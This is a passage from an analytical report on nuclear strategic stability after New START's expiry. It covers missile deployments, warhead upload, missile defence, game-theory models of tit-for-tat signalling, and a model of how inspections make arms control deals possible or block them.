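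Typhon's other deployments are less certain. Even a training deployment to Japan in September 2025 drew a Chinese protest (Chavez, 2025, *China bristles at US Army’s Typhon missile launcher in Japan*). In June 2026, CNN Indonesia reported a plan to install Typhon at a base in Japan (*Jaga-jaga Ancaman Negara Ini, AS Pasang Sistem Rudal Typhon di Jepang*, 2026). The Biden administration announced in 2024 that it would station Typhon in Germany, but the Trump administration has effectively shelved the plan. Germany asked to buy launchers in July 2025 (Höller, 2026, *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*). Ten months later, a German official would not say whether Washington had replied, or promise that a joint European missile would be ready before 2030.

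Russia's comparable weapon is the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus* (Terajima, 2026) reports that Russia has fired it at Ukraine three times, never with nuclear warheads, and done little damage. In December 2025 Russia's Defence Ministry released a picture of an Oreshnik system in Belarus. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) uses satellite images to identify a former airfield five kilometres from the Russian border as the likely site.

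Ukraine's military intelligence chief alleges that a whole Oreshnik brigade is now in Belarus. His agency also says that Russia has no more than ten of the missiles and is not mass-producing them, according to Хартия'97's *Сколько ракет «Орешник» есть у России на начало декабря* (2026), a report on a Belarusian opposition website. Ukraine has reasons to publicise the threat from Belarus and to play down the missile, so neither claim is firm.

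The INF Treaty would have banned land-based versions of both the Oreshnik and the Tomahawk, but the two missiles affect a crisis differently. Ukrainian intelligence puts the Oreshnik's speed at 3,000 to 4,000 metres a second. At that speed it would cover the roughly 1,200 kilometres from the Belarusian site to Berlin in five to seven minutes, plus some time for the slower start of its flight. A Tomahawk flies slower than sound and would need well over an hour. Radars may detect it late because it flies low, but it is still poorly suited to killing leaders before they can react. The Oreshnik leaves very little time to check an alarm, and the country under attack would not know until impact whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

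### Upload

The United States and Russia could both deploy many more warheads without building a single missile. The Federation of American Scientists gives these estimates of what each could add:

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400; part of this would take several years | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 in practice, over many months; 800 to 900 in theory | 200 to 300 |
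| Bombers | Up to 800, hundreds of them within days or weeks | Hundreds, fairly quickly |

The practical limit on warheads for American submarines is below their full capacity because planners do not want every missile fully loaded. If every missile were, a president who wanted to fire two warheads might have to fire eight. Bombers can be armed most quickly, but keeping live nuclear weapons on aircraft risks accidents and terrorist attack.

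Governments want to upload warheads mainly to hit more targets. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, argues in CFR's *Nukes Without Limits?* for a modest American upload because China's growing force gives the United States more targets. Vaynman replies that Russia and China would also add warheads, leaving the United States with the same problem. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the New START negotiations, says upload could compete with the programmes replacing America's old missiles and submarines.

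Where the extra warheads go matters for crisis stability. All 400 deployed American land-based missiles now carry one warhead each, so an enemy that aims two warheads at a silo uses two to destroy at most one. About half of those missiles could carry three. If each attacking warhead had a 0.8 chance of success, two aimed at a missile carrying three would destroy nearly three on average, more than the attacker used. Extra warheads on submarines do not create such a target, although Russian or Chinese planners may still see them as adding to the force that could attack their own silos.

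Neither the United States nor Russia appears to have begun a large upload of warheads. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said in February 2026 that the country kept "non-deployed nuclear capacity" that the president could decide to use. Congress has provided $62 million to reopen the four launch tubes on each missile submarine that the US Navy had closed to comply with New START. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, complained that the United States wanted a "free hand" but said that Washington was not yet officially discussing an increase in warheads. His interview with the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), is evidence only of Moscow's position, but Moscow would have had good reason to publicise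 an American increase if it had seen one.

If an arms race started, it is unclear who would lead. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead, but the Federation of American Scientists thinks Russia faces constraints similar to America's.

### Missile defence

A country builds missile defences to survive an attack, or at least to make a small one pointless. Its opponent may see them as protection against retaliation, which is why Kent and Thaler thought nationwide defences dangerous. According to Acton and colleagues, Chinese and Russian officials fear that American conventional weapons could destroy many of their nuclear forces and that missile defences could then intercept the rest.

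President Trump ordered the Golden Dome programme in January 2025 to defend the United States against missiles from any adversary, including major powers. In September 2026 the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, described the narrower priorities of defending against attacks by smaller hostile states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due by 2028, will mostly connect existing defences. The second, due by 2035, depends on new technology such as directed-energy weapons.

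The most contested part of Golden Dome is a fleet of interceptors in orbit. Twelve companies have passed ground tests of components, and flight tests should begin in 2027. The Space Force will order the fleet only if it decides the idea is workable. Guetlein puts the programme's cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty. The estimates are for different systems, and the higher one is for a defence that would carry out the president's whole order.

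Golden Dome already has funding problems. In November Senate appropriators cut deeply into the programme's $17 billion request in a draft bill, as Lawrence reports in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026). A programme official said work was continuing with money from the previous year, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

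Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, reject the programme on technical and financial grounds. Even if they are right, Russia and China may still react to it. They have to decide now what missiles to build for the 2030s, and a planner in Beijing takes a greater risk by assuming that Golden Dome will fail than by assuming that it will work. The United States could then pay for a defence that does little and face extra missiles built to overcome it.

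The narrower aim of protecting leaders in the capital is easier to justify. Leaders who expect to survive a surprise attack have less reason to launch on an uncertain alarm, and a few interceptors around a capital would not stop hundreds of warheads launched in retaliation. But the order covering major powers is still in force, and a foreign government cannot be sure that the system will stay small.

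### Forces and satellites with two jobs

Acton and colleagues use "entanglement" for the ways in which nuclear and conventional forces affect each other. China's DF-26 missile, for example, reportedly accepts either nuclear or conventional warheads, so an American strike on conventional missiles might destroy nuclear ones by mistake. Nuclear and conventional command systems also overlap. In a study quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*, Acton writes that American early-warning satellites watched only for nuclear missiles until the mid-1980s but now also support conventional operations.

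States combine nuclear and conventional roles because it saves money and because separating them can be militarily disadvantageous. If China kept its nuclear missiles clearly apart from its conventional ones, the United States could attack the conventional missiles with less fear of nuclear escalation.

The danger appears once a conventional war has begun. Suppose China blinds an American early-warning satellite so that its conventional missiles can get past defences in the Pacific. Officials in Washington might think a nuclear attack was coming, an error Acton and colleagues call "misinterpreted warning". Or they might understand the attack correctly but worry that, without the satellite, they could no longer find and destroy Chinese nuclear missiles if the war later turned nuclear. They would then have a reason to act before that "damage-limitation window" closed. American strikes could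 frighten China or Russia in a similar way. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might bomb one to protect its satellites, and Moscow might take this as the start of a disarming attack.

Nothing like this has happened between nuclear powers. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar in 2024 and hit strategic bombers at their bases in 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that leaders can tolerate such attacks without using them. The evidence is limited because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to think a nuclear strike would follow. It would have much more reason to think so if the United States attacked the same targets.

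China and the United States are both developing weapons that could attack satellites. The Pentagon confirmed on 1 December 2026 that China had recently tested a weapon in space, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon says China recently tested a space weapon* (2026). The test reportedly took place in low orbit in October, and one source described the weapon as part of a system for hitting another satellite with a missile or projectile. The United States had disclosed in September that it had its own weapons in orbit, as Trevithick and Altman note in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (2026). The Chinese test gives American officials another reason to suspect an attack if one of their most important warning or communications satellites stops working, although most of those satellites are far higher and a test in low orbit does not show that China can destroy them.

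### Do stronger postures deter or provoke?

People who favour stronger postures usually worry about an opponent that expects an easy victory. They argue that with missiles in the Philippines, China would lose more through aggression, and that withdrawing them at Beijing's request would reward pressure. Critics worry more about an opponent that expects to be attacked, and think the missiles could lead China to add weapons, disperse them earlier or rely more on launch on warning.

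The record since 2024 doesn't settle the argument. Typhon did not stop China's pressure in the South China Sea, where the United States and the Philippines were still condemning its "illegal, coercive, aggressive, and deceptive activities" two years after the launchers arrived. The launchers may have deterred something worse, but the absence of war is poor evidence of that, because China may never have planned one. Critics, in turn, cannot attribute China's original decision to build its silos to Typhon or Golden Dome, because construction began before Typhon reached Asia and before Trump announced Golden Dome. Earlier American missile defences may have contributed to that decision.

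The two camps can agree on some postures. Sending missile submarines to sea makes a first strike less rewarding for the enemy without adding a weapon that could reach its capital in minutes. Acton, writing in 2019, gives another example from the Baltic states, where NATO then had only a small force. If Russia attacked, the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to gain time for reinforcements to arrive. A larger NATO force there would anger Moscow in peacetime, but in a war it would reduce the need for strikes that Russia could mistake for the start of a nuclear attack.

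## How tit-for-tat signalling escalates or restores restraint

A government that sees a rival raise its alert or move missiles closer can match the step, ignore it or offer a concession, and the rival will then respond. Tit-for-tat means answering cooperation with cooperation and a hostile step with a matching hostile step. Two governments that follow this rule can hold each other to a bargain for years, but they can also keep retaliating long after the original cause has gone.

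### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study such exchanges with the prisoner's dilemma. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to limit their weapons or build more, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows how much each state values each outcome.

| | B limits its weapons | B builds more |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits its weapons** | 3 for each | 0 for A, 5 for B |
| **A builds more** | 5 for A, 0 for B | 1 for each |

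A does better by building, whether or not B builds. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. B faces the same payoffs, so in a single round both build and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to cheat, 5), R (the reward for mutual restraint, 3), P (the punishment when both build, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0).

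If the states expect to meet again, the threat of retaliation can make restraint worthwhile. Let w be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is low if leaders care little about the future or doubt that the arrangement will last. Suppose B will hold back until A builds once, and will then build forever. A gets R/(1 − w) in total if it always holds back, and T + wP/(1 − w) if it builds. Holding back is at least as good when

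w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If A cheats, it gains an extra 2 once but loses 2 in every later round, so the threat of retaliation deters A only if it cares at least as much about all the later rounds together as about the present one. When relations deteriorate and both sides expect a treaty to collapse, the weight on later rounds, w, falls, and the same threat may no longer deter cheating.

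Permanent retaliation makes it impossible to restore restraint after a quarrel. Tit-for-tat limits its weapons in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both tournaments that the American political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which computer programs submitted by researchers played the game against each other. Its punishment is milder than permanent retaliation, so it deters only more patient opponents. A could alternate between building and holding back, collecting 5 and 0 in turn, and scores more this way than by constant restraint unless w is at least two-thirds.

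Tit-for-tat signalling cannot restore restraint if one state prefers an arms race to mutual restraint, because retaliation would only lead to the arms race it prefers.

### When one side misreads the other

Suppose states A and B both play tit-for-tat and are both holding back. A then mistakes repair work at one of B's missile bases for a build-up and responds by building up its own forces. In the next round B builds up in response, while A returns to restraint because it saw B hold back in the round before. From then on they take turns retaliating, and each averages a payoff of 2.5 per round.

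A second mistake may end the quarrel, or it may leave both building at once until a third mistake. In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual restraint, half with only one side building and a quarter with both building. The average payoff is

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

This average stays the same however rarely the two sides misread each other, as long as they are as likely to mistake restraint for building as building for restraint. Rarer mistakes only delay the decline from 3.

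Some forgiveness repairs most of the damage. A state that builds once gains 2 immediately. When it returns to restraint in the next round, it loses 3 if its rival retaliates. If the rival forgives a share g of builds, the expected loss is 3 × (1 − g), which exceeds the gain as long as g is below one-third. Two states that each care nearly as much about the future as the present can therefore forgive about one build in three without making it worthwhile to build. If they do, and each misreads one move in a hundred, they average about 2.98.

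Governments can respond to a provocation with a smaller step, or wait to see whether it happens again. The United States and Russia halted on-site inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. Without inspectors to count the warheads on individual missiles, each country is more likely to misread the other's forces.

### Opposite advice for the same hostile act

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two explanations of a rival's hostility. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and tests for weakness, so concessions encourage it. The usual example is the 1938 Munich agreement, in which Britain and France accepted Hitler's demand for part of Czechoslovakia. In the spiral model, the rival is frightened, so threats confirm its fears and lead it to build more arms. This is the security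 dilemma repeated over many rounds. The usual example is Europe before 1914.

Officials should respond to a rival's new missile base with firmness under the deterrence model and with reassurance under the spiral model. Jervis thought neither was right in general, because the correct response depends on the rival's intentions. The base may reveal little about those intentions. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that the rival is expansionist, and that an expansionist government would build the base 90% of the time and a frightened one 60% of the time. Seeing the base should raise their estimate only to 39%.

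A concession that requires sacrifice can be much more informative than a peaceful declaration. If an expansionist government would make the concession one time in ten and a frightened one five times in ten, seeing it made lowers the estimated chance that the government is expansionist from 30% to 8%. A declaration that both would sign equally readily leaves the estimate at 30%.

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had turned a similar idea into a policy in 1962. He proposed that one side announce a series of small unilateral concessions, carry them out on schedule and invite the other side to reciprocate, without demanding a particular response. The side making the concessions would keep its second-strike force, so a hostile rival could gain little, and it would retaliate in a limited way if the rival tried to exploit them. Osgood called this "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in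 tension reduction". It can start an improvement that tit-for-tat cannot, because two tit-for-tat players who are both building weapons will continue until one of them stops by mistake.

Osgood's supporters often cite President Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. But the treaty also followed years of negotiations among the three and the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had frightened leaders on both sides. Gorbachev had less success when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. He repeatedly extended the halt, but the United States continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

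### Evidence of reciprocity between great powers

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman tested for reciprocity between the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. They used three collections of events, compiled largely from press reports, in which researchers had coded each government's actions towards the others on scales running from conflict to cooperation. This gave six series, one for each government's behaviour towards each of the other two.

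Goldstein and Freeman then used vector autoregression, which predicts each series from its own past and the past of all the others. If past American behaviour improves the prediction of Soviet behaviour, even after accounting for what the Soviet Union was already doing, that is evidence that the Soviet Union was responding to the United States. They found a good deal of inertia in how governments behaved, but also reciprocity, with governments tending to answer cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility.

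This inertia supports Osgood's advice to persist, because a government that mostly repeats itself will be slow to answer a single gesture. But the series combine trade, speeches, visits and threats, so they are only indirect evidence about weapons. Press reports also miss secret contacts, and both governments may sometimes have been responding to the same outside event.

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991, described earlier, are the most successful case of reciprocated nuclear restraint. Bush promised to destroy American nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of short-range ground-launched missiles, remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take strategic bombers off alert. Gorbachev matched most of these steps and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. The two countries removed thousands of weapons from service without negotiating a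 treaty.

Bush's announcement had many of the features Osgood recommended. It was public, it took effect without waiting for Moscow, and it left the American second-strike force in place. It was also an easy case, because both governments feared losing control of Soviet warheads as the country broke up after the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, and many of the short-range American weapons had lost their purpose once Germany reunified. Gorbachev therefore already had good reason to take the steps he took. The initiatives included no inspections, and US officials later accused Russia of not completing its share.

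### New START, move by move

Relations were far worse when New START broke down. *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) gives Moscow's reasons for refusing inspections, and the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists Washington's retaliation. Bugos's *Russia Suspends New START* (2023) describes the steps in between. Putin made his later offer at a televised meeting, according to the Kremlin's *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council* (2025).

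| Date | Move | Stated reason | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2022 | Russia bars US inspectors from its nuclear sites | Flight bans and visa rules keep Russian inspectors from reaching the United States; COVID-19 | Washington says the Russians have visas and usable routes |
| November 2022 | Russia postpones a Cairo meeting of the treaty's consultative commission the day before it is due to start | US words and actions over Ukraine | Washington finds Russia in breach for refusing inspections and refusing to set a new date |
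| 21 February 2023 | Russia suspends its participation but keeps to the central limits | The West wants to defeat Russia in Ukraine | Washington calls the suspension legally invalid and offers to talk |
| 30 March 2023 | The United States withholds its half-yearly data | Russia has withheld its own | Russia does not resume the exchange |
| 1 June 2023 | The United States stops treaty notifications, revokes Russian inspectors' visas and withholds data from missile tests | Russia is not carrying out the matching duties | Moscow had refused to change course in talks days earlier |
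| 22 September 2025 | Putin offers to keep the central limits for a year after the treaty expires if the United States does too | To prevent an arms race and preserve some predictability | Trump says it sounds like "a good idea"; Washington gives no formal answer |
| 5 February 2026 | New START expires with no US promise to keep its limits | Trump wants a new, "modernized" treaty | Moscow says neither side has any remaining obligations |
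| 11 February 2026 | Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov says Russia will stay within the limits while the United States does | Washington seems in no hurry to exceed them | On 17 February a US official denies any informal agreement |
| 28 September 2026 | The Kremlin says talks should have started "yesterday" | A new treaty will need long negotiations between experts | No talks begin |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump, Xi and Putin promise a dialogue on nuclear risks | To maintain strategic stability | The next day Ryabkov says there are no grounds to expect formal talks |

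The American countermeasures of 2023 come closest to tit-for-tat. In March and June the United States withheld what Russia had already stopped providing, told Moscow in advance and offered to reverse each step if Russia returned to compliance. It stopped well short of full retaliation by staying within the central limits and continuing to announce missile launches and major exercises under older agreements. In May it made a small concession of the kind Osgood recommended by publishing its overall totals, though it still withheld the detailed data.

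Russia did not return to compliance. Retaliation works by depriving the other side of something it wants, and these measures deprived Russia of very little. According to the US State Department, Moscow had not announced an inspection visit to the United States since February 2020. Russia also knew that it would lose American data when it stopped supplying its own.

### The war in Ukraine

Russia presented its first move as a complaint about reciprocity. Western governments had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia said that its inspectors could not reach the United States while Americans could still reach Russia. The United States disputed this. The Cairo meeting was the obvious place to settle a dispute over travel, but Russian officials called it off on orders from what they described as the "political level", which suggests that travel was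 not the real obstacle.

The war is a better explanation than flights or visas, neither of which featured in Putin's February 2023 conditions for returning to the treaty. He wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and France and Britain to be included in arms control talks. Bugos (2023), in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, quotes Heather Williams, an American analyst who thought Russia had tried and failed to use the treaty as leverage over Ukraine. Andrey Baklitskiy, another arms control researcher, called the suspension a "political decision" that Russia took because relations were bad.

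Moscow also had a security argument. Ukraine had tried to strike some of the bases that American inspectors wanted to visit, and Russia alleged that the United States had helped. The allegation plausibly explains why Russian officers would resist visits in wartime, but it doesn't excuse the suspension under the treaty, which contained no provision for one.

The United States treated New START as separate from the war in Ukraine, so it saw Russia's refusal of inspections as the first hostile move. Russia linked the two, so it saw American weapons for Ukraine as the offence and its own suspension of the treaty as the reply. Both could therefore believe that they were only retaliating. Forgiveness would not have solved this, because Russia wanted a concession that the United States was unwilling to make for the sake of a treaty.

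### China's build-up and Putin's offer

Putin's September 2025 offer resembled an Osgood initiative in that he made it publicly and the United States could have accepted it without negotiating. The Arms Control Association's *Getting the Most Out of New START Before It Expires* pointed out that each president could simply declare he would keep the limits, and that the arrangement would last until one side renounced or exceeded them. The United States and the Soviet Union did much the same with the unratified SALT II treaty in the 1980s.

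But Putin's offer required little of Russia and did not restore inspections or data exchanges. He also said that American missile defences, particularly interceptors in space, could "nullify" it. The United States was already planning such interceptors for Golden Dome, so he had an excuse to withdraw at any time. *Beware Russia Bearing Arms Control Gifts*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, urged American officials to ask why he was making the offer then and whether a different deal might serve them better.

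Trump gave two main reasons for letting the limits lapse. One was Russia's conduct. Wolf (2026) reports in *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits* that Trump said the treaty was being "grossly" violated. The other was China, which he told the New York Times in January 2026 should be part of any new agreement, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

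China's growing arsenal affects the payoffs in the American-Russian game. If restraint with Russia leaves the United States with too few warheads to deter both rivals, mutual restraint is worth less to Washington. Suppose its value falls from 3 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. The minimum weight Washington must place on future payoffs to keep cooperating then rises from 0.5 to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 0.75. If the value falls below 1, Washington would rather both sides build, and no Russian threat or promise can sustain the limits.

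Gottemoeller drew the opposite conclusion from the same build-up. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reports that she told the Senate that facing China's growth and a rapid Russian upload of warheads at the same time would harm American security. So in her view, China's build-up made a temporary deal with Russia more valuable. She has the better case for a one-year deal, because the United States would have needed many months to put extra warheads on its submarines and could have used the year to prepare. Her argument weakens over a longer period as China's arsenal grows.

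Trump also said in the same month that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese, according to Liang, so China's participation was not an absolute condition for him. The build-up explains why Washington lost interest in keeping the old limits, but not why Washington never answered the offer.

### Was there an unwritten deal?

On the day New START expired, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi, who were also discussing Ukraine, had agreed to observe the treaty's limits. One American official said it would have to be a "handshake" deal. State Department arms control specialists had taken no active part.

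The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed that the two sides had discussed the subject and said both would act responsibly. But he called an informal extension "hard to imagine", according to Fortune (2026). Five days later Lavrov made his conditional pledge, and six days after that Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said "I know of no such agreement", as RFE/RL reported.

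Lavrov's pledge is close to pure tit-for-tat, because Russia would limit its forces as long as the United States did. Yeaw's denial does not break the arrangement, which never included an American promise. But without one, neither side has said what it would count as a violation or how large a breach it would tolerate. Each has to work that out from satellite images and the other's budgets.

By autumn, Russian statements were inconsistent. In August an unnamed source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives. In September Peskov called for talks, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026), published on an American anti-war website. Three weeks later, Ryabkov said that the conditions for such a dialogue did not exist, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. Moscow may want talks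 only on its own terms, or it may want Washington to be blamed for the lack of them. Moscow gave up nothing by making either statement, so neither is good evidence of what it would accept.

### The Shenzhen declaration

The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued on 19 November has two sentences about nuclear weapons. One repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The other promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, a hostile line-by-line commentary, Croucher (2026) notes that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda.

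The sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" has a poor record as a signal. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it on 3 January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later. The Arms Control Association points out that the 2022 statement also went further, by expressing a wish to make progress on disarmament. The same five powers have held regular nuclear talks since 2010 without agreeing on any limits. According to Reuters, Putin said after the summit that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

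Ryabkov's statement the next day was therefore less of a reversal than it may seem. He ruled out formal talks with the United States for now, with or without China, but said the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer. He also said it would be rash to reduce stability to nuclear weapons alone, Kommersant reports. Russia had taken the same position in its 2021 talks with the United States, and the declaration had not changed any party's terms.

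### The dispute over nuclear testing

A similar exchange has been under way over nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China signed it but did not ratify it. The largest nuclear powers have voluntarily refrained from testing since the 1990s. In November 2023 Putin withdrew Russia's ratification, saying this put Russia in the same position as the United States. Russian officials promised not to test unless Washington did.

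In late October 2025, days after Russia tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater craft, Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) could not establish whether he meant explosions or missile flights. If he meant explosions, the order went to the wrong department, because the Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads. Later remarks by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clear up the confusion.

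Putin replied on 5 November 2025 that Russia did not plan to abandon its obligations under the test-ban treaty but would respond if the United States or another member conducted a full nuclear test. In September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti.

China makes this exchange harder to control. American officials allege that it has secretly conducted small nuclear tests, which China denies. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method known as decoupling. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with conventional explosives meant to make such tests easier to detect.

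An American test could therefore set off the same kind of echo as a misreading in the repeated game. If Washington tested because it believed China already had, it would see its test as a matching reply, but Moscow and Beijing would see it as the first violation and might test in return. The United States would probably gain least from a new round of testing, because it has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only 45. Experts interviewed for *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. A senior State Department official has nevertheless refused to rule out a full underground test, according to Croucher.

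### The restraints both sides kept

Even after the suspension, Russia and the United States both said they would stay within New START's central limits until it expired, and they appear largely to have done so. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) cites an American assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024 but had not done so on a large scale. Without inspections, the United States could not confirm that Russia was complying.

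In the simplest version of the repeated game, two players who know which round is the last will cheat in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. The United States and Russia knew from 2021 that New START would end on 5 February 2026, yet neither rushed to exceed its limits as the date approached. They probably expected to keep dealing with each other, and to face retaliation, with or without a treaty.

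Restraint also continued after the treaty ended. DeCamp wrote in late September 2026 that there was no sign of extra deployed warheads or launchers on either side. Neither country has resumed full nuclear tests, and both continued to announce missile launches after the 2023 suspension. The evidence so far is consistent with reciprocity, but also with the inertia that Goldstein and Freeman found, together with the time and money that deploying a larger force would take.

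American submarines may soon provide a better test. Russia complained in 2023 that the United States had converted 56 submarine launchers, four on each of 14 submarines, in a way Moscow could not confirm. Congress has now funded their reopening. The United States declared 800 launchers in 2023, exactly the treaty's ceiling, so reopening all 56 would take it over the limit unless it retired others. Exceeding the limit would breach the condition in Lavrov's pledge even if the Navy left every reopened tube empty.

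## Why enemies sometimes agree to limits, and usually do not

Two rivals can hold back for a while without an agreement, but they usually have to bargain for lasting limits, and they rarely succeed. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so agreements that both sides wanted are even rarer.

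If an arms race would leave rivals about as strong relative to each other as before, they could save money by agreeing to limits instead. Fear of cheating is only part of the reason they usually don't, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the inspections are often the obstacle. Inspectors who can find a forbidden weapon may also learn how to attack the base where they looked for it. A workable deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating without making the inspected state easier to attack.

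### What a deal without inspections requires

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B could secretly build a new weapon and state A wants to prevent this. A offers B better terms in their wider dispute as long as B does not arm, and withdraws them if it catches B cheating. If A relies only on its own satellites and spies, such a deal is possible only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

Some of these letters had other meanings in earlier sections. Here:

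- δ is the weight both states give to the next period compared with the present one;
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon;
- τ is the chance that A detects the work if it has not yet succeeded;
- S is what the two states together save by having a deal instead of an arms race or a war;
- k is what one period of secret work costs B;
- W is what B can expect once it has the weapon;
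- V is what B can expect if A catches it and the deal collapses.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating. A can reward B with at most the whole saving, S, and B loses this reward if the weapon appears or if A detects the work beforehand.

Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, k is 0.05, S is 1 and W − V is 4. The temptation is then 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 − 0.05, or 0.33. The left-hand side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 0.33 when τ is about 0.27. If A's satellites and spies have less than about a 27% chance of detecting the work, B will cheat, so A has no reason to offer a deal.

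Doubling W − V to 8 raises the necessary chance of detection to 0.72. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a ban on nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring than a limit of 100, since a few secret weapons matter far more to a state that should have none. The requirement also rises if both states could cheat, because the same saving then has to reward both. The appendix to their *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* accordingly adds the two temptations together. If the numbers above apply to both states, each must have at least a 0.66 chance of catching the other.

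### How inspections can help or hurt

Inspections raise τ, but they may also improve A's prospects in a war. A deal that includes them must still deter secret cheating, and both S and V now depend on what A could do with the inspectors' information. The deal must also give neither state a reason to abandon it openly, which requires

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

X is what A could expect to get if it used the inspectors' information to attack B or win an arms race. The terms after δX are what B could expect to get if it expelled the inspectors and began to arm, with V at its original value because the inspectors have left. The right-hand side is everything the two states have to divide, now and in the future, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. If the left-hand side is larger, no division can keep both states in the deal.

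Hostility raises X, which makes this condition harder to meet. The location of a rival's command post is far more useful to a government that hopes to overthrow that rival than to one on fairly good terms with it. In the table, a conflict would give A 15 and B 4, or 8 if B already had the weapon, so S is still 1 and W − V is still 4. A's satellites and spies alone have a 0.1 chance of detecting cheating. Each extra 0.1 that inspections add to that chance also shifts some of the value of a conflict from B to A.

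| Shift from B to A for each extra 0.1 chance of detection | Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating | Highest chance that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.43 | Yes, within a narrow range |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.32 | No |

The deal fails in the last row because the inspections needed to deter B would give A too much reason to attack, even though B's weapon is no more dangerous there than in the first row.

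Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections gave the inspecting state no military advantage, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, even if the forbidden weapon would be decisive. Their proof assumes that the inspecting state can detect secret work before it has had much chance to succeed. They expect the trade-off between transparency and security to be worst for weapons that are small and easy to hide, for secretive states, and for sites that hold other secrets.

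### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

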